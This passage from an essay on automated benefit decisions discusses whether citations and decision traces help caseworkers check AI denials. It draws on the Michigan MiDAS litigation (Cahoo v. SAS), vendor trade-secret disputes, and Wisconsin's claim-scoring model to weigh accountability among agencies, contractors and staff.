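A citation could help the caseworker check the home care worker's denial, or it could reassure the caseworker enough that she doesn't check it. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI's answers on law-school admission questions and other tasks, sometimes with explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right.

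Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have since argued that an explanation helps a decision-maker only if it lets her verify the answer. Many explanations don't, because checking them takes as much work as solving the problem from scratch. On this view, a section number alone is little help to a caseworker, because she would still have to look up the rule and go through the file herself. If the screen shows three payments beside images of the pay stubs, she can see in seconds that two have the same date.

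The HHS plan made a similar distinction. It classified a chatbot that answers caseworkers' policy questions as low-risk if the chatbot directed them to a section of the manual and they had to confirm the citation before proceeding. The plan didn't specify how a supervisor would know whether caseworkers had confirmed the citation.

An agency could have the caseworker enter the monthly income from the documents before she sees the agent's figure. Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested similar designs, which make people think before they accept advice. Participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they only received an explanation, but they disliked the designs that worked best. The agency could require the extra step only for denials.

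A citation can also narrow what the reviewer looks at. A caseworker who checks only the cited income won't notice that people have been left out of the household, as they were in A.V.'s case.

### The contractors in Michigan

The best-documented attempt to hold vendors responsible is *Cahoo v. SAS*, which grew out of Michigan's false fraud findings. The plaintiffs sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). They relied on section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while acting under state authority. The statute doesn't allow damages against a state itself, which is one reason to sue its employees and contractors.

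The court record shows how a harmful system can result from several parties' decisions:

- The Unemployment Insurance Agency controlled the decision trees, including the one that treated silence as fraud.
- CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, helped write the specification, which called for a system that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". It recommended spreading earnings evenly when there was no better evidence, and changing a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.
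- FAST Enterprises configured almost all of the software, agreed to develop the templates for its letters, and undertook that the system would comply with state and federal law.

CSG had also made two better suggestions: that an examiner review each decision the system proposed, and that the questionnaire make clear it concerned fraud. The agency followed neither.

Both companies argued that they had not caused the harm because the agency had the final say. In March 2021 Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to end the case on that ground. He reasoned in his *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* that the agency could not have built the system without the companies, and that a jury could find the wrongful decisions were a foreseeable result of their work.

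FAST also argued that the statute applies to persons and that the software isn't one. Lawson quoted the appeals court's earlier answer that "MiDAS did not create itself." FAST further argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith when no law banned automated decisions. Lawson pointed to a Michigan statute that already required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims. These rulings allowed the claims to continue but didn't find either company liable. In January 2022, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that FAST's role in the defective forms was still a disputed fact.

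The contractors paid $180,000 in a settlement, according to Ho and colleagues. That is less than half a percent of the system's $47 million price.

The agency's managers paid nothing. Lawson dismissed the claims against three of them, including the head of collections, whose unit pursued the debts but had no part in deciding who owed them. The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, was responsible for approving the forms and any changes to the system, and her name appeared on the fraud notices under "authorized by". She testified that she hadn't known of any real problems. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using the decision trees for fraud, but the record doesn't show whether he told Moffet-Massey or her predecessor.

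The Sixth Circuit (2023) then ruled for both. Officials are immune from damages unless they violated clearly established law, and the court held that the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown such a violation. Michigan had offered them several procedures before it took away any benefits. Ferguson (2023), in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*, reported that the judges were divided and that, despite the ruling, they sharply criticised the state's system.

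The state eventually compensated some of the people it had accused, the contractors paid a small sum, and the managers kept their immunity. A vendor might conclude from the case that it could be sued but wouldn't have to pay much.

### Trade secrets and contract terms

To show that a vendor made a mistake, people have to see how its software works. Idaho called its budget formula a trade secret until a court ordered the state to disclose it. The Houston school district evaluated teachers, and sometimes dismissed them, using scores from SAS, the company that later sold Nevada its SNAP model. SAS kept the source code secret, and neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. In 2017 a federal court held that this could violate due process. The judge reasoned that the proper remedy was to stop the district from using secret scores, so he did not order SAS to publish its code.

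That reasoning applies well to benefit denials. An agency doesn't have to buy a secret system, and a supplier's refusal to allow disclosure doesn't excuse the agency from its own duty to explain. There is little reason to keep the rules engine secret anyway, because the rules in it are supposed to be public law.

The contract should therefore settle most of this. It should give the agency ownership of the decision traces, let hearing officers and claimants' experts examine the software, require the vendor to help identify everyone affected by an error, and specify who pays for errors. FAST had promised the agency that its system would comply with the law, but an agency that itself specified the faulty rule will be slow to enforce such a promise, and claimants usually can't.

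Model developers are a step further from the decision. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions about essential government services without human review. A term like that puts the responsibility on the customer, and Green doubts that the review it requires is effective.

### Civil servants and the system that "taught itself"

Ho and colleagues think the argument over people and software has obscured a shortage of both. During the pandemic, unemployment claims in some states rose to as much as 33 times their normal level. One state estimated it needed at least three times its staff but increased staffing by 42 percent. Agencies had to choose between missing federal deadlines and handing work to software in ways that merit-staffing rules might not allow.

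Wisconsin's unemployment agency had a backlog of 770,000 claims, even after hiring more than 1,300 people. With Google's help, it trained a model on past decisions to score claims that were on hold because staff couldn't immediately verify eligibility. The model either released a claim or left it for a person. The backlog was gone in a month. The head of the division later said that the AI "taught itself all of the eligibility rules" from four million decided claims and "made no mistakes".

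State auditors found that the model's projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5 to 26.8 percent over the six months the agency used it, and that the agency had relied on its initial tests instead of continuing to check accuracy. Those rates may be no worse than people's. By the Department of Labor's quality measure, roughly 29 to 33 percent of decisions have faults, but that measure also counts poor explanations, so the two figures aren't comparable.

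The claim about the rules is also misleading. A model trained on past decisions learns what tended to lead to approval, including any mistakes staff made regularly, but it doesn't contain a rule that an agency could cite in a denial notice. Officials said Wisconsin's tool never denied anyone, which made this less dangerous. If the tool had issued denials, the only ground the agency could honestly have cited was that a person's claim resembled others that staff had denied.

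Ho and colleagues argue that agencies should have to evaluate both people and software. The *Mathews* test depends partly on the risk of error, which nobody can estimate without measuring. They cite the Internal Revenue Service to show that measuring is possible. In 1978 Congress asked for an audit of the agency's telephone help, which found 87 percent of answers correct on a small sample. The agency later built its own system of test calls and reported 91.4 percent accuracy on tax law questions in 2023. No comparable system exists for the phone lines that SNAP and unemployment claimants use.

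This is a persuasive reason to stop treating a caseworker's approval as a safeguard in itself. But an accuracy rate doesn't give the person denied a reason. Even if a system is right 95 percent of the time, the home care worker still needs to know whether it was wrong about her, and she can learn that only from the facts of her own case. Evaluation also takes staff, and an agency that can't hire enough people to answer its phones will struggle to hire people who can audit a model.

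### What a citation and a decision trace add

**Authority to decide.** A trace can show who or what made a decision. Michigan's witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, a plaintiff in *Cahoo*. But the system's log marked each change of status "batch", meaning an automatic step, and the changes happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Without that log, her lawyers would have had only the agency's account. A trace can't make a decision lawful, however. If SNAP rules reserve a denial for a merit employee, a trace showing that an agent issued it proves a violation.

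A citation helps most with the duty to explain, because it gives the home care worker the three payments and their dates without her having to ask. The trace lets the agency defend or withdraw the decision at a hearing, and it would supply the record that FNS wants states to be able to audit. Neither the citation nor the trace can show why the legislature set the income limit where it did, or why the agent misread the pay stub.

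The agency can search its stored traces for other people whose pay stubs the agent counted twice, and work out what it owes them. But having the traces doesn't provide the money or create a legal duty to cover losses beyond the missed benefits. She still has to pay the credit card interest herself unless a court or the legislature decides otherwise.

**Exposure to sanction.** The trace can help show whether the vendor's agent, the agency's rule or the caseworker's approval was at fault, which makes it harder for the parties to blame each other. But it usually includes the caseworker's name and the seconds she spent on the file, and not the names of the people who set her quota and chose the software. Geskey's warnings about Michigan's decision trees came out in a deposition years later. The record for each coded rule should therefore name the officials who approved it and preserve any objections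 they received.
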